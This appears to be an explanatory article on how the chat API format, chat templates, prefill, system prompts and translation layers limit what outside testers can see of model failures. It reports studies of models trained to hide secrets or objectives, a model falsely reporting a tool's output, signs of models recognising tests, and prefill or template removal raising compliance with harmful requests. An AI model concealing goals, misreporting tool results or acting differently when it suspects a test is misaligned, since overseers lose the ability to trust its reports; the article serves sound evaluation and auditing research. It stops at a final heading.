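# How the standard chat API shapes which AI model failures outside testers can see

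## The chat API and what outside testers do with it

A program uses a chat API to send a language model a list of messages, each labelled with its speaker, and to receive the model's next message. The company that runs the model is called the provider. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the most widely copied version, Chat Completions, in March 2023. Software companies use it and its imitations to build products such as customer-service bots and coding assistants.

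Outside testers, who evaluate a model without working for its developer, use the same interface. They include academics, government institutes, auditors and hobbyists. They send thousands of questions or tasks and check the replies for failures such as invented facts, flattery, dangerous instructions or cheating on an assignment. OpenAI designed the format for people building products, and testers have had to make do with it.

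### From next tokens to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The provider's software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. For example, it will write the second half of a newspaper article if given the first. Post-training, a further round of training on example conversations and rated answers, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

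Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run models themselves, explains that a chat model, like a base model, continues a sequence of tokens. So one piece of software has to turn the list of messages into a single sequence, and another has to turn the model's continuation back into a message.

### One request and one reply

The smallest useful request has two fields, a model name and a list of messages. The table lists the parts of the sample in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the format.

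| Field | Value in the sample | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | | |
| model | gpt-6.2-astra | The model the sender wants |
| messages: role | user | Whose words the message holds |
| messages: content | Say hello in one sentence. | The words themselves |
| **Reply** | | |
| id | a string starting "chatcmpl" | A unique identifier for this reply |
| object | chat.completion | The type of thing the server returned |
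| created | 1741569952 | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| model | gpt-6.2-astra | The model name the server reports |
| choices: index | 0 | The position of this answer, if there are several |
| message: role | assistant | The label for the model's words |
| message: content | Hello! How can I assist you today? | The answer |
| message: refusal | empty | A separate place for a refusal |
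| message: annotations | empty | Notes on the text, such as web citations |
| logprobs | empty | Log-probabilities: the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token |
| finish_reason | stop | Why the text ended |
| usage | 19 tokens in, 10 out, 29 in all | Token counts, with a breakdown that includes hidden reasoning tokens |
| service_tier | default | The speed and price class |

The sample's figures are illustrative. Its creation time converts to 10 March 2025, long before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so somebody at OpenAI evidently changed the model's name and left the rest alone. *OpenAI Compatible API Implementation Variance*, a 2025 blog post, reports a real exchange in which several providers were sent the single word "Hi", followed by an empty assistant message. OpenAI's server counted 12 input tokens and Anthropic's counted 8. Most of those tokens are presumably formatting that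 the provider added around the word.

OpenAI's *Chat* defines system and developer messages for the developer's standing instructions (newer OpenAI models use the developer label), user messages for the end user, assistant messages for the model's earlier answers, and tool messages for the results of functions the model has called. The sender keeps the transcript and resends all of it with every request. Optional settings control sampling randomness, cap the length of the answer, list the functions the model may call, or request the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. The newest models no longer support several of these settings.

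### From the request to the tester's log

The chat template is the first piece of software in the chain. It turns the list of messages into the single string of tokens the model reads, adding control tokens around each message to show who is speaking. In its guide, Hugging Face compares two models that different teams trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's template wraps the user's words in a pair of instruction marks, and the other's puts a speaker mark before every message. According to the guide, either model performs drastically worse when given the other's marks.

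Many templates also end the string with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. A person who runs the model can write the first words of the answer after the marker, and the model continues from there. This is called a prefill, and it works only because the model still generates its answers by continuing text.

Templates can add words as well as punctuation. Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* reproduces the format OpenAI used at the 2023 launch. Its example begins with a system message that gives the model its name, asks for concise answers, and states a knowledge cutoff and the current date. OpenAI has since published the equivalent format, Harmony, for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces). In the worked example, a developer supplies two functions and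 one instruction, to answer in riddles. The model also receives a statement that it is ChatGPT, two dates, a reasoning level, and rules about which of three output channels to use.

A safety classifier, a separate program that can stop requests or replies, may check the input before the model runs and the output before it leaves the provider. After the model has written its tokens, a parser sorts them into fields. With Harmony, the model writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answer into named channels of the same stream, and the parser has to separate them. The provider then chooses which of these its server passes on.

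Testers use a test harness, which is software that sends the requests, runs any functions the model calls, and records and scores the replies. It may score a reply by comparing it with an answer key, searching it for phrases, or asking a second model to grade it. The harness stores each reply in the form the parser produced, and nearly every published result is based on a log of this kind.

Chat templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of one model and found that, with reasoning switched off, the templates for the two larger sizes insert an empty reasoning section just before the answer, while those for the two smaller sizes do not. The researchers kept each model's own template on the grounds that the small models had never seen the other prefix in training. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in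 Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one of the two model families tested received a default system message about being a helpful assistant, because its template inserts one, and the other family did not. Even a single model can have conflicting versions of its template. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b listed places where the template shipped with the model differs from OpenAI's published format, mostly around tool calls.

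Some evidence suggests that such details change a safety result. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well models distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and ran gpt-oss-20b under three templates. The default template produced substantially higher scores than the other two. This comparison covers one model and three data points, and the paper's explanation, that the developer had tuned the default template, is a guess.

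A larger comparison suggests otherwise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested every model both with its chat template and in plain text, to see whether the template causes sycophancy, the tendency to give in to whatever answer someone suggests. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour, but it did change the size of some effects. Mistral's post-trained model held to its answers by a margin of roughly 5 to 8 logits (raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) in plain text and 14 to 16 in chat.

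So the template may matter a lot or hardly at all, and testers can find out by running the test with and without it. Researchers who have the model's weights can do this. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 open models both ways, using the widely used open-source LM Evaluation Harness. Customers of a closed model can't turn the template off. OpenAI's older endpoint took raw text and continued it, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that endpoint as unsupported for the model.

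### How one company's format spread

That raw-text interface, called Completions, came first. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025), an account from inside OpenAI, describes how a developer gave the model a prompt and the model continued the text. After post-training produced models that answered like a conversational partner, OpenAI built Chat Completions for them in a single weekend.

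OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, presented messages as a replacement for unstructured text and noted in a parenthesis that the server still turned them into tokens. The new model cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models, which probably helped adoption.

Competitors copied the format so that a customer could switch models by changing an address and a key. Fast Company Middle East describes the result as an informal standard across the industry, and in March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called it an "ad-hoc standard" (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI API*). Nobody had written the standard down, and that December Willison (2025) counted "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations" and wished for a proper specification with a compliance test.

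Where a provider keeps its own format, translation software can convert requests into it. LiteLLM, an open-source library, lets a program written for one provider work with many others. Claude, Anthropic's model, takes its system prompt in a separate field, so LiteLLM pulls the system messages out of an OpenAI-style list, joins them and moves them there, as the University of San Francisco's *System Prompts in LLMs and Their Treatment* (2025) explains to students. Testers can therefore use one harness to put the same questions to every major model, though each model receives a version translated for its provider's format.

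In March 2025, OpenAI released the Responses API, which replaces the list of messages with a list of typed items, such as messages, function calls and pieces of reasoning. The items arrive in the order the model produced them. The server can store the conversation and run tools such as web search before it returns anything. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer format for all new projects, though OpenAI still supports Chat Completions.

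Reasoning models write out working before they answer. Chat Completions discards this working between calls, while Responses keeps it. With GPT-5, OpenAI measured a 3% gain on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, from switching to Responses with the same prompt and setup. Coffey and Mital report a 5% gain on a test of tool use. A tester using Chat Completions, the older endpoint, was therefore measuring a slightly weaker system with the same weights.

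Testers no longer have this choice with some newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so a harness that supports only Chat Completions can ask the model questions but cannot give it tools.

Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide* that OpenAI had another motive for the redesign, which was to carry reasoning from one turn to the next without showing it to the customer. Coffey and Mital don't really dispute this. They include harmful content and competition among their reasons for keeping the raw reasoning hidden, and they describe the encrypted storage as a feature.

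On 15 January 2026, a group project released Open Responses (2026), a public specification for any provider based on the Responses format. Its announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Open Responses for the Open Source Community*, lists simpler evaluation as one of the aims, since testers could log every provider's results in one schema.

Two services can both comply fully with the shared schema, though, and still differ greatly in how much they let a tester see. Under Open Responses' *Specification*, a provider may return a model's reasoning in full, as a summary, as an encrypted block, or not at all. A later revision made log-probabilities optional too. Providers may also add their own item types and run tools inside their own systems. InfoQ (2026) gives the example of a provider that searches documents and summarises the findings before it returns a single result.

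### Where the copies still differ

The differences that matter most for testing are those that raise no error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists how its version of the Chat Completions API handles each field, and marks many of them "Ignored". If a test harness asks Claude for log-probabilities and sets a random seed to make the run repeatable, the server accepts the request, ignores both settings and returns a normal-looking answer, so the tester's configuration file records a seed that had no effect. Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Vertex AI* states that any unsupported parameter is ignored.

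Translation layers can lose material in the same way. LiteLLM, for example, drops any non-text content from the system prompt when it converts an Anthropic-style request for OpenAI's Responses API, according to its *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*.

Failures that return an error do less damage, because somebody notices them. When the blogger sent an empty assistant message, Google's server returned an error, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's replied with a greeting. When GPT-6 Astra came out, older versions of LiteLLM recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names that began with "gpt-5", so they missed the new model and passed on settings it does not accept. OpenAI rejected the requests until users upgraded LiteLLM or changed the settings by hand, according to LiteLLM's notes for the release. This inconvenienced users but produced no false results.

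### Three things a test can be about

People with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. They cannot inspect the weights, watch the computation or retrain the model. A chat API gives roughly this kind of access, but the black box also contains the template, the classifiers and the parser.

It helps to ask whether a test examines the weights, the model as served, or the finished product. A developer may release the weights for download or serve them through several different systems. The model as served is the weights plus everything the provider has added around them on a particular day. The finished product, such as the ChatGPT app, has its own system prompt, tools, memory and filters.

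A fault can affect one of these without affecting the others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it announced in its *Changelog* that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that made both models worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers with image tasks to rerun their evaluations. Image tests run during those three days accurately measured the models as served but were misleading about what the models themselves could do.

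Products also diverge from the API over time. At the 2023 launch, OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo as the same model ChatGPT used, and Snap was already running its My AI chatbot on that API. Both products used the same weights, with different instructions and users. Today OpenAI offers an alias, chat-latest, that points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying subscribers and is regularly updated. A tester who uses the alias gets ChatGPT's model without the rest of ChatGPT, and may get a different model next month.

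### What it takes for a failure to count

A model's bad habit will show up in an outside tester's results only if the tester can send the input that triggers it, the tester receives the model's own output, and the scorer recognises the failure in that output.

Anthropic's compatibility endpoint provides a small example of each going wrong. A tester who wants to know how Claude reacts to a new system instruction halfway through a conversation can't test this there, because the server moves every system message to the top. A tester who wants to compare Claude's reasoning with its answer can't do so either, because the endpoint leaves out the reasoning. And a harness that counts refusals by checking the refusal field will find none, however often Claude declines, because the field is always empty on this endpoint. Anthropic's native API does better on the first two, because it allows system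 messages mid-conversation and can return a summary of the reasoning. But testers have to know to switch to it, and nothing in the compatibility endpoint's replies would prompt them to.

The same breaks can also make testers see failures that never happened. If the server has moved an instruction to the top, Claude may appear to obey it too early. If a classifier stops a request and the harness records that as a refusal by the model, the model looks more cautious than it is.

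## Which parts of a conversation the message roles let a tester control

A tester with an API key can write almost every part of a conversation. The server generally has no way to check the role labels, so the tester can write the user's messages, add results from a web search that never happened, or insert an earlier answer that the model never gave. But the tester cannot choose whose turn the model writes next, because the server always starts an assistant turn.

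| Role | Who writes it in a finished product | What a tester can write | Can the tester have the model write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System or developer | The provider and the company building the product | Their own instructions, but no changes to text the provider adds | No |
| User | The person typing | Anything | No |
| Assistant | The model | Earlier answers, within limits that some providers have begun to tighten | Yes, but usually only from its first word |
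| Tool | The software that ran the function | Any result, real or invented | No |

Providers revise these permissions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude began to accept system messages partway through a conversation on 28 May 2026, with the release of Opus 4.8. Before then, testers who wanted to know how Claude handles a mid-conversation change of instructions had to put the new instructions in a user message, which is a different test. In September, Anthropic added a trial version of the feature, in which a system message applies for one turn and the model doesn't see it afterwards.

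Because the model always writes as the assistant, testers can't have it write the user's next message or continue plain text with no template. On most leading closed models they also can't write the start of an answer and have the model finish it. Anyone who runs the weights can do all of this by editing the template. Most evidence from these tests therefore comes from open models and from developers' own staff.

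### Sampling the user's turn

Developers train chat models on whole conversations, so a model has seen plenty of user messages and can produce them. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested how well 11 open-weight models do this. They gave each model a question, let it answer, and then opened a user turn for it to write instead of an assistant turn. A second model judged whether the message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human raters fairly well.

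At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, none of the 11 models produced a follow-up more than 1.4% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, although the largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of the problems. Across all five benchmarks, the Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the original question word for word. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often kept planning as if it were still the assistant. But on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of expert-level science questions, the gpt-oss models produced follow-ups 17–21% of the time.

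Raising the temperature to 1, which allows less likely tokens to be sampled, affected some models much more than others. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0% to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, while gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.1% on GSM8K.

This measures conversational awareness, or how well a model anticipates a person's reaction. The questions were harmless and the judge wasn't looking for dangerous content, so it doesn't measure safety. But it does warn safety testers that an uninformative user turn proves very little. A tester who sampled Qwen3.5-27B's user turn at temperature 0 would get the maths question back, and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

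The preceding text also affects how often a model produces a follow-up. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, because the answer now had an obvious problem to point out. Qwen3.5-27B still produced no follow-ups.

### What auditors found in the user's turn

The idea of looking for a model's secrets by having it write the user's turn comes from a 2025 audit at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then compared how well teams with different access could find it. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), they reasoned that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects the assistant character, so the same model might reveal more when it writes as the user. Later researchers count the audit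 among the technique's successes because the model, writing as the user, disclosed things it had learned to withhold as the assistant.

Cywiński and colleagues tested the idea quantitatively with three kinds of model, each trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying it had that knowledge. One gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and refused to decode it. The last gave hints about a secret word without saying it. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess each secret from the output.

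When the auditor sampled the user's turn, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and the encoded instruction. It did much worse with the secret word, probably because training had suppressed that one word so strongly. Techniques that read the models' internal activity helped less overall.

These were easy secrets, though, because a guess at the user's gender is right half the time and each model acquired its secret in a single short round of training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic case in Chinese open-weight models. These models often refuse or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong. They occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

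On two Qwen3 models, sampling the user's turn produced less honest text than asking the question. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The larger one usually finished the user's message and then went on to write an answer, which was almost always still censored.

Qwen3 may have kept its real secrets because it is bad at writing user messages, rather than because real secrets are harder to extract than artificial ones. The artificial secrets were in models from different families, Gemma and Llama. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3.5 models are poor at writing user messages even about arithmetic.

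Anthropic has also used the technique on its own commercial models. For Claude Opus 4.5's system card (the testing report a developer publishes when it releases a model), Anthropic took transcripts from scenarios that test whether an AI agent will do something harmful, such as blackmail, and had the model write the user's next message. Sometimes the model wrote "this is a test" as the user, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.

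Anthropic took this as further evidence that the model recognised such transcripts as possible evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but the user's turn shows only that the model considers a test a plausible explanation for the conversation. To check whether recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic separately suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Misbehaviour rose slightly in the blackmail scenario under some of these interventions and didn't change in two other scenarios.

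In another example, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model a tool that returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. When researchers then had the model write the user's next turn, they got replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

Anthropic read these replies as a sign that the model recognised its report as false. The replies alone would be weak evidence, since people also ask "are you sure?" about correct answers, and the wrong figure was in the transcript. Readings of the model's internal activity supported Anthropic's interpretation. They also suggested that the false report began innocently, with the model working out the right answer before calling the tool and that answer overriding the tool's.

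An outside tester with an ordinary API key could have seen the false report about the tool, but couldn't have sampled the user's turn to investigate it. Cywiński and colleagues class user-turn sampling as a black-box technique, but call it "non-standard". Providers could offer it without releasing model weights.

### Taking the template away

Some researchers have removed all or part of the template to see how much a model's caution depends on the format. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of this kind from a study of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The study included the original small models for comparison. The table shows the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, that each original model complied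 with.

| Model | Standard template | Without start and end markers | Without role markers | Request alone, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

All three models complied least often under the standard template, but otherwise there wasn't much of a pattern. Llama became steadily less cautious as more of the template was removed. Qwen was least cautious when only the role markers were removed, and more cautious again when the rest was removed too. Gemma changed by only a few points.

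Refusals depend partly on the chat format, which makes sense because developers teach them mostly in that format. But each model still declined at least half of the requests in every condition. The earlier comparison suggests that sycophancy also depends partly on the format.

The models in the table have 2 to 3 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for today's large models. If larger models behave similarly, a company that hosts an open model with a faulty template could be serving a less cautious model than the one the developer tested, even though the weights are the same.

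Removing the template can also bring out suppressed knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on censored topics and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They compared about half a dozen ways of getting honest answers from the two Qwen3 models, and plain text with no template was among the most effective. It also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty when asked normally. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

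The missing template is at most part of the explanation for this. The researchers' plain-text prompt showed a transcript in which a censored AI dodges the question, then a note saying that a more objective AI would answer differently. The model then had to write the objective AI's answer. The researchers think this framing accounts for much of the result, but they didn't report a test of the same framing inside the normal template, which would have separated its effect from the template's.

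A technique that needs no special access did about as well on the three large models. The researchers put 16 earlier questions and truthful answers into the conversation before the sensitive question. Most chat APIs allow this because testers can write earlier assistant messages. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote in its reasoning that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, which seemed to make it more likely to answer. In this case, a tester limited to the assistant's turn could have uncovered much of the same information.

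### Starting the model's answer for it

Prefill helps testers separate the information a model has from what it would output without the prefill. Testers can also use it to keep the answer format constant so that scoring software can find the answer, or to start the model just after a mistake to see whether it detects the mistake.

Cywiński and colleagues asked their secret-keeping models what the secret was and began the reply with "My secret is:". The results resembled those from the user's turn, with success above 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction but much lower for the secret word. *Spilling the Beans* credits prefill with recovering partial hints about the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 audit. Casademunt and colleagues began the censored Qwen3 models' answers by restating the question as a statement. The models refused less and gave more correct facts, but the smaller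 model also made more false statements.

A model that has to continue "My secret is:" will write something whether or not it has a secret. In these experiments, the researchers knew the truth and could check the answer against it. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would need another test, such as whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly, or whether a similar model without the suspected training gives it too.

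Developers can also train a model to withstand prefill. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on, includes instructions for rewriting a model's answers so that they begin with a given prefill but don't hint at the hidden behaviour. If prefill reveals no hidden behaviour, the model may have none, or it may have been trained this way.

### How Claude lost prefill

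For a while, Anthropic's API offered prefill and OpenAI's didn't. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models to report their own hidden objectives, needed prefill as a baseline, but it also needed fine-tuning, which OpenAI's API allowed and Anthropic's didn't. On OpenAI's models, the researchers wrote earlier assistant turns instead, which they considered a weaker method. They then tested prefill on Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the difference between the two methods.

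That was in November 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefill. Claude Fable 5, released in June, returns an error if a request includes a prefill. Anthropic has also been retiring older models. It withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June, so repeating the *Spilling the Beans* comparison now requires permission through Anthropic's programme for outside researchers.

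Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its release notes, but the most likely reason is misuse, because prefill can get models to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the section on prefill comes between one on harmful system prompts and one headed "Other misuse dimensions", which suggests that Anthropic already saw prefill as a way to misuse its models.

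There may also be a technical reason. Newer Claude models reason before they answer, and on Fable 5 customers can't turn the reasoning off. A prefilled answer fits awkwardly into that sequence. Casademunt and colleagues had a related problem with the smaller Qwen3 model. It kept reasoning even when they tried to skip that step, which made prefill less effective.

If the decision to disallow prefill was meant to prevent misuse, it is easy to defend, because a provider can't readily tell an auditor's prefill from an attacker's, and far more people have API keys than carry out audits. But the provider could still allow prefill for vetted testers, and the risk of misuse is no reason to refuse them.

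The lack of prefill has also limited tests by Anthropic's own staff. For the Opus 4.6 system card, they wanted to know whether the model would imagine instructions from a fictional company that appears in a well-known alignment experiment. The test required the model to start reasoning inside a particular tag. Since Opus 4.6 doesn't accept prefill through the API, the researchers put the tag in the user's message and hoped the model would use it. An early version of the model did, and it described the fictional company's instructions before deciding against following them. But a negative result from this kind of test is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the tag.

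The withdrawal has also caused confusion about where the limit comes from. A customer of Databricks, which resells access to Claude, sent Claude Opus 4.7 requests that ended with a partly written answer. Anthropic had dropped prefill one version earlier, and the requests failed with an error that began "This model does not support assistant message prefill." The customer, cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, wrongly assumed that Anthropic's own API would accept them. A Databricks employee agreed that Databricks's software was to blame and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic.

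The customer got rid of the error with a small program that deleted the partly written answer and forwarded the rest of the request. A tester who used this program in a test harness would record a prefill that the model never received. If the model then kept its secret, it would appear from the log to have passed a prefill test.

### Failures that customers can't reach

A provider could fairly object that most of this doesn't matter. If customers can only talk to the assistant, a failure that appears in the user's turn or without the chat template can't hurt them.

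For a closed model behind an API, the objection is largely right about harmful requests. No customer can remove the template from Claude, so no customer will experience the rate at which Claude might comply without one. A tester who reported that rate as the model's safety score would be misleading people. But providers decide what customers can reach, and they sometimes change it. Customers could prefill Claude's answers until February 2026, and since May they have been able to insert system messages partway through a conversation. A test of something customers can't do today may describe something they can do in six months.

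This objection doesn't hold for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads Qwen or DeepSeek can have it generate text in any role, prefill any answer, and delete the template. They might do this to misuse the model or by setting it up incorrectly. Testing these models only through a hosted chat API leaves out conditions that real users will create.

AI agents that read each other's messages are a less clear case. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that models' weakness at writing user turns helps explain why they struggle when developers have them play users or work with other models, but the researchers didn't test any such system. In most agent systems, each model still writes as the assistant and receives the other agent's words in a user or tool message. A tester can reproduce that with an ordinary chat API, if they think to send the kind of text another model would write.

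The best reason to test outside the assistant's turn is that it helps explain failures inside it. When Qwen3 gives a false answer about Falun Gong in the assistant's turn, any tester can see it. But the tester can't tell from that one answer whether the model lacks the facts or has learned to suppress them. More training data on the subject might fix a lack of knowledge, but it would do little about suppression.

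The grading instructions from Claude Opus 4.5 matter for a similar reason. Customers will never receive them, but they suggest that the model could tell when it was in one of Anthropic's test scenarios. Anthropic no longer treats those scenarios as its main evidence on whether the model would misbehave as an agent.

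## How system prompts separate the tested model from the product

Most finished products put a system prompt before the user's messages. It may set the assistant's name and tone, describe its tools, and add rules for subjects such as elections or medical advice. A tester who sends a user's question through a chat API usually reaches the model without these instructions and may get a different answer.

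### Whose instructions come first

Message roles also determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI defines developer messages as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". If a bank's developer message limits the assistant to banking and a customer asks for a poem, the model should decline. In OpenAI's Harmony format, system messages have the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. An instruction hidden in a web page that the model fetched with a tool should therefore have the lowest priority.

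Models learn this order in training. OpenAI researchers described one method in 2024. They generated conversations in which instructions of different rank either agreed or conflicted. They trained the model to follow all the instructions when they agreed, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one when they conflicted.

Models learn to put the system prompt above a user's message, but they often fail to follow this order on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) notes. Testers can check whether a model follows this order with their own system prompt, but not whether it obeys a provider's hidden prompt, because they don't know what instructions that prompt contains.

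### Four ways to start a conversation

| What the model reads before the question | How this happens | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tester sends no system prompt, and nobody else adds one | The model's trained habits |
| The tester's prompt | The tester writes it | The model under instructions that customers may never use |
| A default prompt | The template or provider inserts it | The model plus a choice the tester didn't make and may not know about |
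| The product's prompt, memory and tools | The tester uses the app | The product, for that account on that day |

Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the tester sends none. With a closed model, the tester can't see whether this has happened.

Some open models have no system role. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models that read images refuse harmful requests, left Molmo2 out of its comparison of system prompts because it has no such role. The researchers could have put the instructions at the start of the user's message but judged the results would not be directly comparable. A test harness that made this substitution automatically would give some models a high-priority instruction and others an ordinary user request, and report both sets of results under the same benchmark name.

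### What a system prompt does to refusals

XSTest, a standard safety benchmark, has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 similarly worded requests that are unsafe. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested one model on it with and without a safety-minded system prompt. Adding the prompt raised the model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on the unsafe requests (39 more refusals) and from 13.2% to 24.0% on the harmless ones (27 more).

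The model might have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, or it might just have become readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

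- discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the model separates safe from unsafe requests better;
- the response criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower when the model refuses more readily.

In one study, researchers gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of detail. Prompts that stressed refusing harmful requests produced an average criterion of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that stressed direct answers (a lower criterion means a model refuses more readily). The difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. A model with average discriminability, the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, would refuse about 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse but did not significantly change discriminability,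 which varied much more between models than between prompts.

This study's main analysis leaves out the condition with no system prompt, and the three leading closed models received only 28 to 30 requests each. A person checked 105 of those models' responses, and the automated labels matched the person's labels for only 69% of them.

*PsychoSafe* includes a condition with no system prompt. By the same formulas, the criterion falls from 0.44 to −0.04, while discriminability rises only from 1.34 to 1.50. So a refusal rate measured without a system prompt is a poor guide to the rate in a product that has one, but a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones probably carries over better.

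### The 2024 election tests

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts. They put 26 questions that a voter might ask to five models through their APIs. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, majorities of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. For example, GPT-4 answered that Texans could wear a MAGA hat to vote, although Texas bans campaign clothing at the polls.

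A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. The test used Meta's Llama 2, which was for developers, while the public would use the Meta AI app. Roberts said the app had directed people to official sources for most of the same questions. Google also said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic was about to introduce a pop-up that sent voters to a reliable website, but it would not appear through the API.

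The testers had acknowledged this limitation but argued that voters would meet the API versions anyway, often without knowing it, in products that other companies had built. Llama 2 was already running in chatbots from Perplexity Labs and Poe. Meta's guide made developers responsible for assessing risks but didn't mention elections. Roberts wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned them, Burke (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

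The test showed what a developer would get from Llama 2 before adding any safeguards, though Meta was right that it didn't measure Meta AI.

Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer apps. In *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, it reported that Meta AI linked to a government website and Gemini suggested a Google search, as their makers had said they would. ChatGPT and Claude didn't send voters to the sites their makers had promised, although both now got the Texas question right.

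This seems to support the companies, but the two tests differed in more than whether they used the API or the apps. The API test used GPT-4, while the app test used ChatGPT 3.5. Anthropic released Claude 3 between the tests, and Proof News had already sent the questions to the companies. The better answers could have come from the apps' safeguards, a different model, or advance notice.

The companies have since built more election safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, OpenAI announced that it would take voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and results from the Associated Press, and noted that ChatGPT also searches the web. Anthropic uses banners. A bare API request includes neither banners nor search, so it would probably represent these apps even less well than it did in 2024.

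Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The questions and scoring differed from those used in 2024, so the difference between the two error rates doesn't measure the companies' progress.

Testing the apps directly can be difficult. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, wanted to test chatbots on questions about state elections, but technical limits stopped it from collecting answers automatically from Google's and OpenAI's apps. It used their APIs instead, and warned that the results might give only limited insight into what ordinary users see.

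### Measuring the difference

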